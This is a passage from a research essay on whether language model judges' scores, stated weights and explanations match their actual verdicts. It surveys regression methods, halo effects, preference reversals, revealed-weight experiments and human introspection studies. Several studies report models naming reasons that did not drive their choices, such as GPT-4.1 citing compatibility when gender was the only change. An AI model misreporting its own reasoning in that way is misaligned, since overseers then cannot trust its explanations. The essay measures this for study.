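For DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, all five factor scores together predicted the verdict only slightly better than guessing the average. Reasoning made the scores more predictive for both models that offered it, but more than half of the variation remained unexplained. The polynomial terms never added more than 0.037, so most of the remaining variation does not come from smooth interactions between the listed factors. All four judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may do better.

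Some of the unexplained variation may come from judges following the prompt, which asks them to reweight the factors for each task, whereas the regression fits one set of weights to all the questions. Suppose a judge scores two unrelated factors with the same average and spread. It weights them 0.8 and 0.2 on coding questions, and 0.2 and 0.8 on an equal number of writing questions. Even if it applies those weights perfectly, the regression will give each factor a weight of 0.5, and R² will be 0.74, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's. Feuer and colleagues define a version of the analysis with separate weights for clusters of questions, but the values in the table come from a single set of weights.

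Missing scores are another source of noise. If the software could not find a factor score in the judge's response, it recorded "no preference". This happened to 13–17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores in the runs without reasoning, and to 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. These false ties weaken the link between scores and verdicts, but they are unlikely to explain an R² near 0.10 on their own. If 17% of responses lost all their factor scores at random, and the verdicts otherwise followed scores that centred on a tie, R² would still be 0.83. QwQ-32B's adherence was also about the same in two runs where 5.2% and 0.8% of its scores were missing.

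The benchmark's published ranking shows none of this. Arena-Hard Auto turns the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times, and computes one chess-style rating per model. After this step the linear R² rises to 0.998. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion hides the judge's inconsistency behind an orderly ranking. The small number of data points may also improve the fit. Each run covered about a dozen models, and if the regression used one rating for each, the polynomial model had enough coefficients (21) to fit the ratings perfectly however the judge had behaved.

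### A perfect score with the wrong weights

Suppose a judge grades reports on accuracy, clarity and layout, each from 0 to 10. It states that the three count equally and passes any report with an overall grade above 5. In fact its overall grades follow a different rule exactly:

overall grade = 0.7a + 0.1b + 0.2c

where a, b and c are the scores for accuracy, clarity and layout. The regression will find the weights 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, predict every grade without error, and return an R² of 1.

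Now take a report that scores 2 for accuracy, 9 for clarity and 6 for layout:

- Stated rule: (2 + 9 + 6) / 3 = 5.67
- Rule in use: 0.7 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.5

The report should pass under the stated weights, but the judge fails it. Schematic adherence cannot detect this mismatch because the regression estimates weights from the verdicts without using the stated ones. A high value shows that some weighting of the scores predicts the verdicts well, but the judge may still not have used the stated weights.

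A stricter version would hold the stated weights fixed. If tᵢ is the total that the stated weights give for judgement i, then

R²(stated) = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

If the three scores vary independently with the same average and spread, this comes to 0.62 for the judge above. The misstated weights cause the entire drop from 1 to 0.62. The fixed version only works when the judge has stated numerical weights, but the Arena-Hard Auto prompt asks judges to think about weights without requiring numbers. Revealed weights show which weights a model uses, so that they can be compared with the ones it states.

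### When the verdicts barely vary

R² compares the regression's errors with the spread of the verdicts, so it can fall just because the verdicts are close together. Suppose the differences between a judge's overall grades and the grades predicted from its factor scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On a mixed batch of reports, where the grades have a standard deviation of 2 points, R² is 1 − 0.25/4, or 0.94. On a batch of similar reports, where the grades have a standard deviation of 0.6, R² is 1 − 0.25/0.36, or 0.31, even though the grades follow the factor scores just as closely.

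This could affect Arena-Hard Auto, where one run compared GPT-4 mostly with models of about 8 billion parameters. If a judge preferred GPT-4 nearly every time, its verdicts would cluster at one end of a five-step scale, and much of the remaining variation would come from rounding to the nearest step. Reporting the typical error in points alongside R² would show whether this had happened. Comparing two judges on R² is safe only if their verdicts have a similar spread.

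The same issue complicates a later use of the measure. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) convert schematic adherence into a sensitivity, √(1 − R²), which is 0.51 for an R² of 0.738 and 0.95 for an R² of 0.095. They report that this sensitivity tends to be much larger than a judge's sensitivity to formatting. They measure sensitivity to formatting by rewording answers without changing their content and recording how far the scores move. But √(1 − R²) is the error as a fraction of the spread of the verdicts, while the formatting measure is in points on the judge's scale, so the comparison would be firmer if both were in points.

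### Halo effects and factor collapse

A halo effect, by contrast, raises R². Suppose a judge forms one overall impression of an answer, reports it as the verdict, and produces five factor scores by adding a little random variation to it. These scores will predict the verdict very well even though the judge never assessed any factor separately.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the idea of the halo effect to Edward Thorndike's 1920 work on human ratings. To avoid this effect, its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs.

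Feuer and colleagues found what looks like an extreme case. Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of factors were above 0.93, where 1 means the answers rank in the same order on both factors. They call this factor collapse, because five supposedly distinct criteria then carry little more information than one. The rubric may have contributed, since its definitions of correctness and conciseness both include the remark that short answers typically score higher, and correctness also covers following instructions about style.

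The high correlations are hard to reconcile with the low R² values. If a single impression produced both the verdict and five factor scores that correlated at 0.93, R² would be about 0.985, far higher than any judge's. Using different weights for different kinds of question would not explain the gap either. In the example of the judge with different weights for coding and writing, R² would rise from 0.74 to 0.99 if the two factors correlated at 0.93, because it hardly matters which of two nearly identical scores gets the larger weight. The verdicts may have depended on something that the factor scores left out. Alternatively, the correlations may describe averages over many questions and be weaker in individual judgements.

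High correlations do not prove a halo effect, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. The models in one Arena-Hard Auto run ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that probably did badly on nearly everything. Such a wide range in quality would produce strong correlations even if the judge assessed each factor carefully.

*LLM Judges as Raters* deals with this by removing the effects of each essay's overall quality and each rater's severity, then measuring how strongly the remaining errors in the trait scores correlate. Before the adjustment, the trait scores of its twelve judges correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. Afterwards, the average correlation, or residual halo, was 0.264, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. Among trained human raters, one group had almost no residual halo (0.00 to 0.07), while another had about 0.26, close to the judges' average.

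Scoring each factor in its own call reduces the halo effect, but it can also change the scores. When Feuer and colleagues tried it, the absolute scores changed dramatically, while the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, but it is less reassuring for a user who compares a single tally with a pass mark, because the result then depends on the absolute scores.

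### Scores and choices in separate conversations

In the Arena-Hard Auto test, the judge writes its factor scores first and still has them in its context when it gives the verdict, so the scores can influence the verdict. Asking for scores and choices in separate conversations removes that influence, so any agreement has to come from the model's assessment of the options.

TrustJudge, by Wang and colleagues, compares models' ratings with their pairwise choices. Of the four main judges, Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest conflict rate at 23.32%, followed by GPT-4o at 27.95%, Llama-3.1-8B at 29.73% and Llama-3.2-3B at 36.65%. A reasoning model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 58.75%, so reasoning does not always help the way it did on Arena-Hard Auto. The researchers suspect that the model's training in mathematics damaged its ability to judge.

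Wang and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to coarse scales. In one of their examples, the judge assigned a probability of 0.62 to a score of 3 and 0.38 to a score of 4. The printed score would be 3, but the probability-weighted average is 3.38. Another answer with 0.95 on 3 and 0.05 on 4 would also get a printed score of 3, but its average would be 3.05. If the judge preferred the first answer in a direct comparison, this would count as a conflict even though the judge's underlying assessment was consistent. A finer scale and probability-weighted averages lowered the conflict rate for all four judges, but Llama-3.2-3B still had conflicts in 29.15% of pairs.

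Position bias also inflates the rates. The researchers ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the results differed. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore gets only ties, and a tie conflicts with any pair of unequal scores.

Wang and colleagues tested whether conflicts are less common when the judge considers a single factor and so has less to trade off. They used 120 questions, with separate prompts for factuality, coherence and helpfulness. The average conflict rate was 52.20% for Llama-3.1-70B, 49.43% for Gemma-2-27B and 45.73% for Qwen2.5-32B. These answers came from a different sample, so the figures can't be compared directly with the overall rates. They suggest that a factor score in a tally may disagree with the model's own comparison of two options on that factor.

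### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Ties and coarse scales matter less when the model can name any price. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people often choose a gamble with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet ask a higher selling price for the second. For example, someone might choose a 90% chance of $4 over a 20% chance of $18 but ask more for the second, although both are worth $3.60 on average. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

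A preregistered experiment in 2026 found the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, plus eight control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the models chose a gamble, priced the safer one and priced the riskier one in separate calls. The experiment used three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, for a total of 25,920 calls across the four models.

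Let c be the share of calls in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and v the probability that it prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

I = c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term covers choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher, and the second covers the reverse. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, I is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.59.

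Random answers alone can make I large. A model that tosses a coin for every answer has an I of 0.5. The experiment therefore also measured the gap between c and v, which is the smallest amount of disagreement compatible with those two percentages. The gap is 0.45 in the example and zero for the model that tosses a coin.

In the main prompt format, the inconsistency rate averaged 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The minimum disagreement was 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest, so chance can't account for most of the inconsistency. At the highest settings, 25.4 of the 30.7 percentage points came from choosing the safer gamble while pricing the riskier one higher. Inconsistency was low on the control pairs, so the models could compare gambles well enough when probability and prize favored the same one.

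One explanation, from research on people, is that asking for a price draws attention to the prize, because both are amounts of money, while asking for a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. If so, a model may weigh the same factors differently when it scores an option than when it chooses one, and each answer could accurately reflect the weights it used for that question. The experiment can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as the models having learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversals. Either way, weights inferred from a model's ratings may not describe its choices.

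### Numerical estimates against surface cues

Shifting weights could explain the reversals in choices between gambles, which involve a trade-off, but they can't explain inconsistent answers when only one factor matters and the correct answer is a fact. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten openly available models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for the length of each. They covered ten attributes, including the populations of cities, the heights of buildings and the hotness of peppers. They posed each comparison in six wordings and with the two items in both orders.

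The models' own estimates ranked the pairs correctly much more often than their direct answers did. Many models therefore gave the wrong answer even though their estimates implied the right one.

The researchers also tested whether three surface cues predicted the choices: which name came first, which was more popular (judged by page views), and which was more closely associated with words such as "longest". For the smallest models, a simple regression on these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own estimates did. The regression had a slight advantage because it was fitted to each model's past choices, while the rule of following the estimates was not. Still, the cues have no bearing on how long a river is, and order alone had a large effect. Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured.

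The larger models, at up to 32 billion parameters, relied more on their own estimates, especially when those estimates were far apart or accurate. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised the agreement between their estimates and choices by 5 to 9 percentage points. Some disagreement remained, partly because the models gave different estimates while reasoning than when asked directly.

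These models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how often a frontier model would make the same mistake. But it shows that a model can produce a sound score and then choose on some other basis, which would normally lead to a low R² between scores and verdicts. R² could still be high for a model that ignored its estimates if popularity correlated with size in the test questions. Lehmann and colleagues guarded against this in part of their analysis by balancing the questions so that each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time.

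### Renumbering the scale

Factor scores can also depend on how the rubric numbers its levels. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers but kept the descriptions, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". Subtracting a reversed score from 6 converts it back to the original five-point scale. If a judge follows the descriptions, its converted score should match its original score.

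Judges don't always repeat their own grades even when nothing changes, so the researchers also ran the original rubric twice. They measure the effect of renumbering as

Δ = A(floor) − A(flip)

where A(floor) is the share of identical grades across two runs of the original rubric, and A(flip) is the share of identical grades across the original and reversed rubrics. In tests of seven judges on five benchmarks, Δ was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 0.02, the researchers' threshold for a meaningful effect, in 30.

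The measured effect of renumbering depends heavily on the baseline, which is how often a model repeats its grade under an unchanged rubric. In grading summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave the same grade after reversal in 80.8% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 81.9%. Their baselines were 97.7% and 86.2%, so renumbering reduced agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma but only 4 for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on this task, at 25 points. The measure counts a change of one level the same as a change of four, so it doesn't show how far grades moved.

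The effect also differed between factors. For most judges, it was smallest for a summary's consistency with its source, which a judge can check against the text, and larger for coherence or relevance. Renumbering could therefore shift some entries in a tally more than others and change the total, even if the weights stayed the same. R² might not reveal the problem, because a judge that favours 4 whatever the number stands for will do so in both its factor scores and its verdict, and the two will still agree.

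Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging the scores. On the two benchmarks with graded human ratings, this improved agreement with people in 13 of 14 cases, mostly by small amounts. The method doubles the number of calls, and they don't assume that the errors in the two directions cancel out.

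## Are the stated weights the ones that its choices reveal?

The clinic's tally gives time saved a weight of 0.40 and privacy a weight of 0.15. To check those numbers, a researcher has to watch the model make many decisions and needs facts about the options that don't come from the model. Revealed weights are therefore calculated using attributes the researcher sets, unlike schematic adherence, which relies on a judge's own factor scores.

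### Estimating weights from choices

The researcher writes many pairs of options that differ on a few attributes and asks the model to choose one option from each pair. Suppose every attribute has three levels, coded −1 for low, 0 for medium and 1 for high, and higher is always better. The difference on an attribute is

d = level of option A − level of option B

and it runs from −2 to +2. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the choices:

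log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + … + βₙdₙ

p is the probability that the model chooses A. The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when both options are equally likely and rises as A becomes more likely. The constant β₀ captures any tendency to choose the option labelled A, whatever it contains. Each other coefficient β is the revealed weight of one attribute, and βd, the weight times the difference on that attribute, is its contribution to the choice. The formula is the same additive rule, except that the total determines a probability instead of a verdict.

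The method works only if the attributes vary separately. If every product with good privacy in the test were also expensive, the regression couldn't separate a liking for privacy from a liking for high prices. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that choices outside the laboratory often have this problem, because real options tend to differ in many ways at once. They turned a statistical model's guesses about people's preferences into plain language and let the people edit them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each, the edits improved predictions of choices that the model had not seen. What people say about their preferences can therefore add information that their choices lack.

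The coefficients also have no fixed unit. If two models have the same priorities but one answers more erratically, all of its coefficients will be smaller. Researchers can compare relative sizes instead, for instance by dividing each coefficient by their sum.

Suppose that a researcher has run several hundred such choices for the clinic's model, and that the regression returned the weights in this invented table. The constant is zero. The model now has to choose between two scheduling products:

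| Attribute | Product A | Product B | Difference | Revealed weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | high | low | +2 | 0.5 | +1.0 |
| Ease of training | low | medium | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Affordability | low | high | −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Privacy | high | medium | +1 | 1.4 | +1.4 |
| Total | | | | | +1.1 |

A total of +1.1 means a 75% chance of choosing A. The model chooses A and names time saved as the most important attribute. Privacy contributed more to the total, at +1.4 against +1.0 for time saved, although the model's answer sounds sensible because A's biggest lead is in time saved. If both products had medium privacy, the total would fall to −0.3 and B would become the more likely choice. If both saved a medium amount of time, the total would be +0.1 and A would still be slightly more likely.

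When scaled to sum to 1, the revealed weights are 0.19 for time saved and 0.52 for privacy, compared with 0.40 and 0.15 in the model's tally. This comparison is fair only if both sets of weights refer to the same range of quality, from the worst product under consideration to the best.

A factor's weight also differs from its contribution to a particular choice. If two products are equally private, privacy contributes nothing to the choice between them, however heavily the model weights it. An explanation that cites privacy in such a case might be right about the model's priorities but wrong about what decided the choice.

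### Freedman and Toni's experiment

Freedman and Toni ran this kind of test on three themes. The model had to choose the drug that would best improve a patient's outcome, the best policy for a community, or the best software for a small engineering team, in each case over five years. Each option had four attributes. The drugs differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients stick to the treatment. The policies differed in effectiveness, safety, compliance and how easy they are to carry out. The software differed in capability, reliability, maintainability and how easily a team can adopt it.

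The researchers kept the goals and attributes vague so that no option was obviously correct. Every choice involved a trade-off because each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

They fitted the regressions on 400 problems and tested them on another 100. Each problem appeared in four versions, with the attributes in one of two orders and either option labelled A. The models answered every version three times, which gave 1,200 test answers for each theme and model setting. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without thinking. Each combination of theme and model setting had its own regression.

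The model had to give its choice and then the single most important attribute, in a form such as "A. Safety.", so naming the attribute can't have caused the choice.

On the test problems, the regression predicted the model's choice 80.4% of the time. Predictions were right 69.2% of the time when every attribute had the same weight, and 63.4% when they came from counting the attributes on which each option was better. So the models' choices followed unequal weights that carried over to new problems.

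The models were less good at naming what drove those choices. Freedman and Toni define the revealed driver as the attribute that contributes most towards the option the regression predicts. The attribute the model named matched it 61.0% of the time. The rate was 69.7% for policy, 57.4% for drugs and 55.9% for software, with large differences between models:

| Model | Drugs | Drugs, thinking | Policy | Policy, thinking | Software | Software, thinking |
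|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 66.5% | 72.2% | 80.4% | 85.2% | 61.7% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 51.1% | 60.3% | 55.4% | 75.0% | 36.8% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.2% | 63.3% | 70.3% | 78.9% | 59.4% | 64.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.8% | 42.0% | 66.3% | 45.8% | 49.7% | 42.9% |

Thinking raised the rate in every theme for three of the four models and lowered it in every theme for Ministral. The regression also predicted Ministral's choices much less accurately with thinking, at about 65%, so the driver it identified was less certain. Ministral's two settings are separately trained versions of the model, so it is hard to attribute the difference to thinking alone.

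The researchers also used the decisiveness scores described earlier, which the model gave in a fresh conversation. They added up the signed scores to reach a verdict, following Freedman and Toni's work on argumentative language models, which compute a verdict from separately scored arguments. This verdict matched the option that the regression predicted in 76.7% of cases. The attribute with the largest score matched the revealed driver in 61.3%, almost exactly the same rate as when the model named an attribute directly.

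Some models seem to have rated partly how much an attribute matters in general, although the prompt asked how much it mattered in the specific case. In three of the eight settings, models gave tied attributes a positive score in about 88% of cases, even though a tie can't affect the choice. Those scores averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for attributes on which the options differed. Ties add nothing to the sum, so these scores didn't affect it, but mixing in general importance may have distorted the other scores.

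To test whether the models would name any attribute they were shown, the researchers used two control themes that replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label. The models named these irrelevant attributes as the driver in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. They were the driver in 1.1% to 1.6% of cases according to the regression, and in 1.1% to 1.3% according to the score-based judge. The models could therefore tell relevant attributes from irrelevant ones, which is much easier than ranking the relevant ones.

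### What 61% agreement means

A model that always gave a good reason for its own choice could in practice score at most about 80% on this test. In about 20% of cases, the regression predicts the option the model rejected, and the attribute it identifies as the driver favours that option. If the model names an attribute that favours its actual choice, the test counts this as a mismatch.

Guessing would also match the driver more often than the 25% that four attributes suggest. Often only one or two attributes favour the chosen option, and the driver must be one of them when the regression predicts the choice correctly. If the three attribute levels were equally common, a model that picked at random among the attributes favouring its choice would match the driver roughly half the time. On this rough calculation, 61% is a modest improvement on picking a favourable attribute at random.

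Close cases make the disagreement look worse than it is. If privacy had contributed +1.05 to the choice of product A and time saved +1.0, naming time saved would hardly have been a mistake. Freedman and Toni therefore sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions in favour of the option the model actually chose. (This gap is not the same as a tally's margin.)

| Gap between the top two contributions | Named attribute differs from driver | Judge's top attribute differs from driver |
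|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter of cases | 42.0% | 55.3% |
| Largest quarter of cases | 11.0% | 18.8% |

Part of this improvement arises because the gap tends to be large when only one attribute favours the chosen option, and the model then has only one plausible attribute to name. Even so, the models named a different attribute in a ninth of the clearest cases.

To find out whether the disagreements mattered, the researchers edited the options. They did this in three settings, all without thinking: GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policy and Ministral-3-14B on software. One edit removed an attribute from view, and the other set it to medium for both options. In 314 cases the attribute the model named differed from the driver behind its actual choice:

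| Edit | Choice changed after editing the revealed driver | Choice changed after editing the named attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 186 (59.2%) | 113 (36.0%) |
| Set it to medium for both | 187 (59.6%) | 96 (30.6%) |

When the two accounts disagreed, the regression more often identified the attribute that the choice depended on. The named attribute may also have had some influence, but its figures are hard to interpret because some choices would have changed without any edit. Across all models in the main experiment, two answers to different versions or repeats of the same problem gave the same option only 73.3% of the time. Such random changes affect both columns, so they don't explain why editing the driver had the larger effect.

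The score-based judge was more consistent than the direct answers but no more accurate. Its choices agreed with one another in 83.8% of comparisons between versions or repeats, ten points more than the direct choices. Its most common choice for each problem matched the regression's prediction 73.8% of the time, compared with 87.0% for the direct choices. For the top attribute, the two methods were nearly equal, at 56.4% for the judge and 57.2% for the direct answers.

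### How far to trust the regression

The regression's reconstruction of the decision could itself be wrong. A gap between low and high might affect the model's choices far more than two separate steps, or safety might matter only when efficacy is good. Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives. One gave each attribute separate weights for one-step and two-step differences. The other predicted each choice mainly from the model's choices in training problems with exactly the same four differences, which allows for any interaction between attributes. Agreement with the named attribute was 60.9% and 60.5%, against 61.0% for the main regression. On the three main themes, the alternatives picked the same driver as the main regression in 96% and 93% of cases.

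These checks make it unlikely that the simple formula produced the result, though they can't rule out an error that all three regressions share. Each regression describes average behaviour over many problems, whereas the model reports on a single choice. If chance variation in its reasoning led a model to weigh efficacy more heavily in one choice, and it reported this correctly, the report would still fail the test. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues got round part of this problem in 2025 by training known weights into a model before asking it to report them.

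The tasks were also artificial, since few real decisions are presented as a table with four attributes at three levels, and the models were small. A further test compared plans to protect a hospital from cyberattacks, using six attributes. The regression matched 84.7% of GPT-5-mini's choices and 89.0% of Qwen3-14B's, but the attribute the model named matched the one that drove its choices in 64.4% and 56.0% of cases, respectively. That extends the finding to a second design, though this one also used a table of levels.

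With realistic material, the researcher has to measure the attributes instead of setting them. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people said which qualities they valued in an AI's responses and then rated actual responses. Their stated priorities had almost no relation to their ratings when the researchers measured those qualities with features of the text, but the relation was positive when they used other participants' impressions of the same qualities. Most of the text measures corresponded poorly to what readers perceived, so at least some of the apparent gap between stated priorities and ratings came from the measurement. Similarly, a researcher who measured "clarity" by sentence length might conclude that a language model judge misreports its weight for clarity, when the judge actually uses the word in a different sense.

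### Stated principles and choices in scenarios

Other researchers have compared general principles with particular choices, usually without estimating weights. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, and put ten wordings of each to the models. They then placed the same principle in concrete scenarios and forced a choice between two options. Their basic measure is

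D = |P(principle in scenarios) − P(principle when asked in general)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in half of the scenarios, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both models from early 2025. D varied widely between questions, from 0.061 to 1.000 for GPT-4.1.

In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. Playing a man called Peter, it chose a very attractive woman over a better-paid woman of average looks. Playing a woman called Kate, with the same looks and income as Peter and equivalent options, it chose the better-paid man. When the researchers asked why, it cited compatibility and long-term goals but didn't mention gender, the only thing that had changed.

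That is good evidence that the explanation was inaccurate, but weaker evidence that the model's preferences were contradictory, since the general question was about what people prioritise and not what the model would choose. GPT-4.1 also accepted sacrificing one life to save five, but declined to steer a car into two people to avoid five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, though a person could hold both views without contradiction. They also say that sensitivity to context isn't necessarily a fault. A weight of 0.40 for time saved in a decision about office software doesn't imply the same weight in a decision about hospital equipment, so a fair test of a tally has to use the same kind of decision.

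The answer format can also create or hide a gap. Gu and colleagues had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral in 84% of its answers to the general questions, though it did choose in the scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when models could give a neutral answer to the general questions, their stated values correlated much more strongly with their forced choices in scenarios, because weak preferences dropped out of the comparison. When models could also stay neutral in the scenarios, many repeatedly answered "depends" or "equal preference", and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Forced choices record weak and strong preferences in the same way, so a reported gap is hard to interpret without knowing which answers the model could give.

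### How well people report their own weights

Psychologists were comparing stated weights with regression weights long before language models existed. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in a 1971 paper, which Edwards (1971) introduced in *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*. In these studies, experts and students judged many cases described by a few cues. They tended to overestimate the weight they gave to minor cues and underestimate how much they relied on a few major ones. A judge might claim to weigh four factors about equally when one accounts for most of the verdicts.

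In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices, and that their explanations are mostly plausible theories about why anyone would choose that way. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None of them gave position as a reason.

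Recent work on weights gives a more favourable picture of people's self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked participants to make 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then to report how much each attribute had counted. In the two studies of homes, the average correlation between the weights a person reported and the weights their choices revealed was 0.80 and 0.86. For films it was 0.57. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict this correlation for homes, and their average guess was 0.44.

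About half the participants in the studies of homes had used only one attribute, which made an accurate report easy. Without those participants, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Accurate reporting was also easier because the attributes were laid out in a table and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing.

Morris and colleagues criticise the studies of the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone multiplies each attribute by a weight and adds the results. They fitted several rules to each person's choices and found that only 40% of people used the full additive rule. Others looked at a single attribute, gave several attributes the same weight, or noted which option was better on each attribute but not by how much. Someone who uses one of these shortcuts and describes it correctly can seem not to know how they chose if the researcher fits the wrong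 rule. Research on language models could repeat that mistake, although Freedman and Toni's alternative regressions give some protection against it.

People reported their weights less accurately when choosing schools. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people make 14 choices, each among three imaginary schools with seven attributes, and then say what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.34 to 0.54. Earlier research had usually found 0.40 to 0.70. Parents of teenagers did no better than a general sample.

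The two sets of correlations measure slightly different things. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person could rank the attributes correctly. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, for each attribute, whether the people who claimed to give it more weight actually did. Fourteen choices per person also give a much rougher estimate of the revealed weights than a hundred.

Cash and Oppenheimer measured how much that roughness mattered, which the studies of language models described here did not do. They simulated respondents who followed their stated weights exactly and gave them the same survey. Even these respondents reached an average correlation of only about 0.79, so the survey itself accounts for the gap between 0.79 and 1. The same simulation would be easy to run for a language model. Researchers could generate choices that follow its stated weights with a realistic amount of randomness,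 then use the test to measure how well the two match.

They also found that applying people's stated weights instead of their revealed ones would have changed the chosen school in 16% to 21% of cases. Two quite different sets of weights can often lead to the same choice, because one option is better under both. For the clinic, the share of changed choices may be the more useful number, since it measures how often a wrong weight would lead someone to expect the wrong verdict.

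Past choices may be a better guide than statements to what someone will choose next. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI predicted people's later choices from either their own descriptions of their preferences or a record of their earlier choices. It did better on average with the earlier choices, and two well-selected ones were enough to match the descriptions.

The human correlations can't be compared with Freedman and Toni's 61%, which measures only whether the model named the right attribute, not how accurately it reported the other three weights. But another part of the human research does apply to language models. Morris and colleagues showed each decider's choices to a second person and paid that observer for guessing the weights correctly. The observers' guesses correlated with the revealed weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the correlations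 for the deciders' own reports. The deciders evidently knew something about their decisions that the choices alone didn't show.

The language models showed no sign of a similar advantage. Freedman and Toni's score-based judge rated the attributes in a new conversation, without seeing which option the model had chosen. It identified the driver revealed by the model's choices as often as the model did when it named an attribute straight after choosing. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge was the same model and presumably shared its general priorities. Still, if a model could report what had swayed it in a particular choice, its direct answers should have been more accurate than the judge's.

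## Does the tally produce the verdict, or is it written to fit?

A model whose stated weights matched its choices exactly might still reach its verdicts without using the tally. To test this, a researcher has to change the tally and see whether the verdict changes.

### Editing one score

Suppose the clinic's model writes its usual tally, with a total of −0.8, and recommends rejection. The researcher copies the tally but changes the score for time saved from +6 to +9, which raises the total to +0.4. The researcher then gives the model the same question and the edited tally, as if it had written the tally itself, and lets it write only the verdict. If the model now recommends adoption, the tally probably influenced the verdict.

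A single switch proves little, because the model might have answered differently on a second run anyway. The researcher therefore also needs edits that should make no difference. Lowering time saved to +3 is a change of the same size, and raising it to +7 is a change in the same direction, but both leave the total negative, so the model should still recommend rejection. The influence of the tally is then

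E = F(reversing edits) − F(other edits)

where F is the share of runs in which the verdict changes. If reversing edits change the verdict in 70% of runs and the other edits change it in 10%, E is 60 percentage points.

The printed total complicates matters, because the model may copy its verdict from that line without looking at the scores. Different edits help to separate the possibilities:

| Edit | If the verdict changes | If the verdict stays the same |
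|---|---|---|
| Score, product and total together | The model used the tally | The score didn't matter to the model, or the model distrusted it |
| Score alone, leaving the old product and total | The model worked from the scores | The model relied on the old figures or ignored the tally |
| Total alone, leaving the scores | The model relied on the total | The model worked from the scores or ignored the tally |

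A model can have good reason to ignore an edited score. If the clinic's question says that the software saves ten minutes a week, a score of +9 for time saved is far too high, and a model that still recommends rejection may be relying on the facts in the question instead. Edits therefore work best on scores that the facts don't determine.

If the verdict follows the edit, the model derived it from the tally. But the model may still have chosen the original scores to suit a conclusion. It might have leaned towards rejection as soon as it processed the question, given privacy −8 to match, and then added the scores correctly. The edit would then reverse the verdict just as reliably as if the model had scored every consideration on its merits.

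One way to test whether the model fits its scores to a conclusion is to edit the first row and let the model write the other rows and the verdict. Changing the score for time saved gives the model no reason to change its score for cost. If time saved is raised to +9 and the model then lowers cost from −5 to −8, the total is −0.2, which still supports rejection. One such change could be chance, but if the later scores regularly moved in whichever direction restored the original verdict, the model would seem to be fitting them to that verdict. A halo effect would instead raise the other scores along with the first.

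### Cutting, corrupting, rewording and replacing the reasoning

Editing a tally is a special case of a method that Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* in 2023. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, mostly three to six sentences long, and altered them in four ways.

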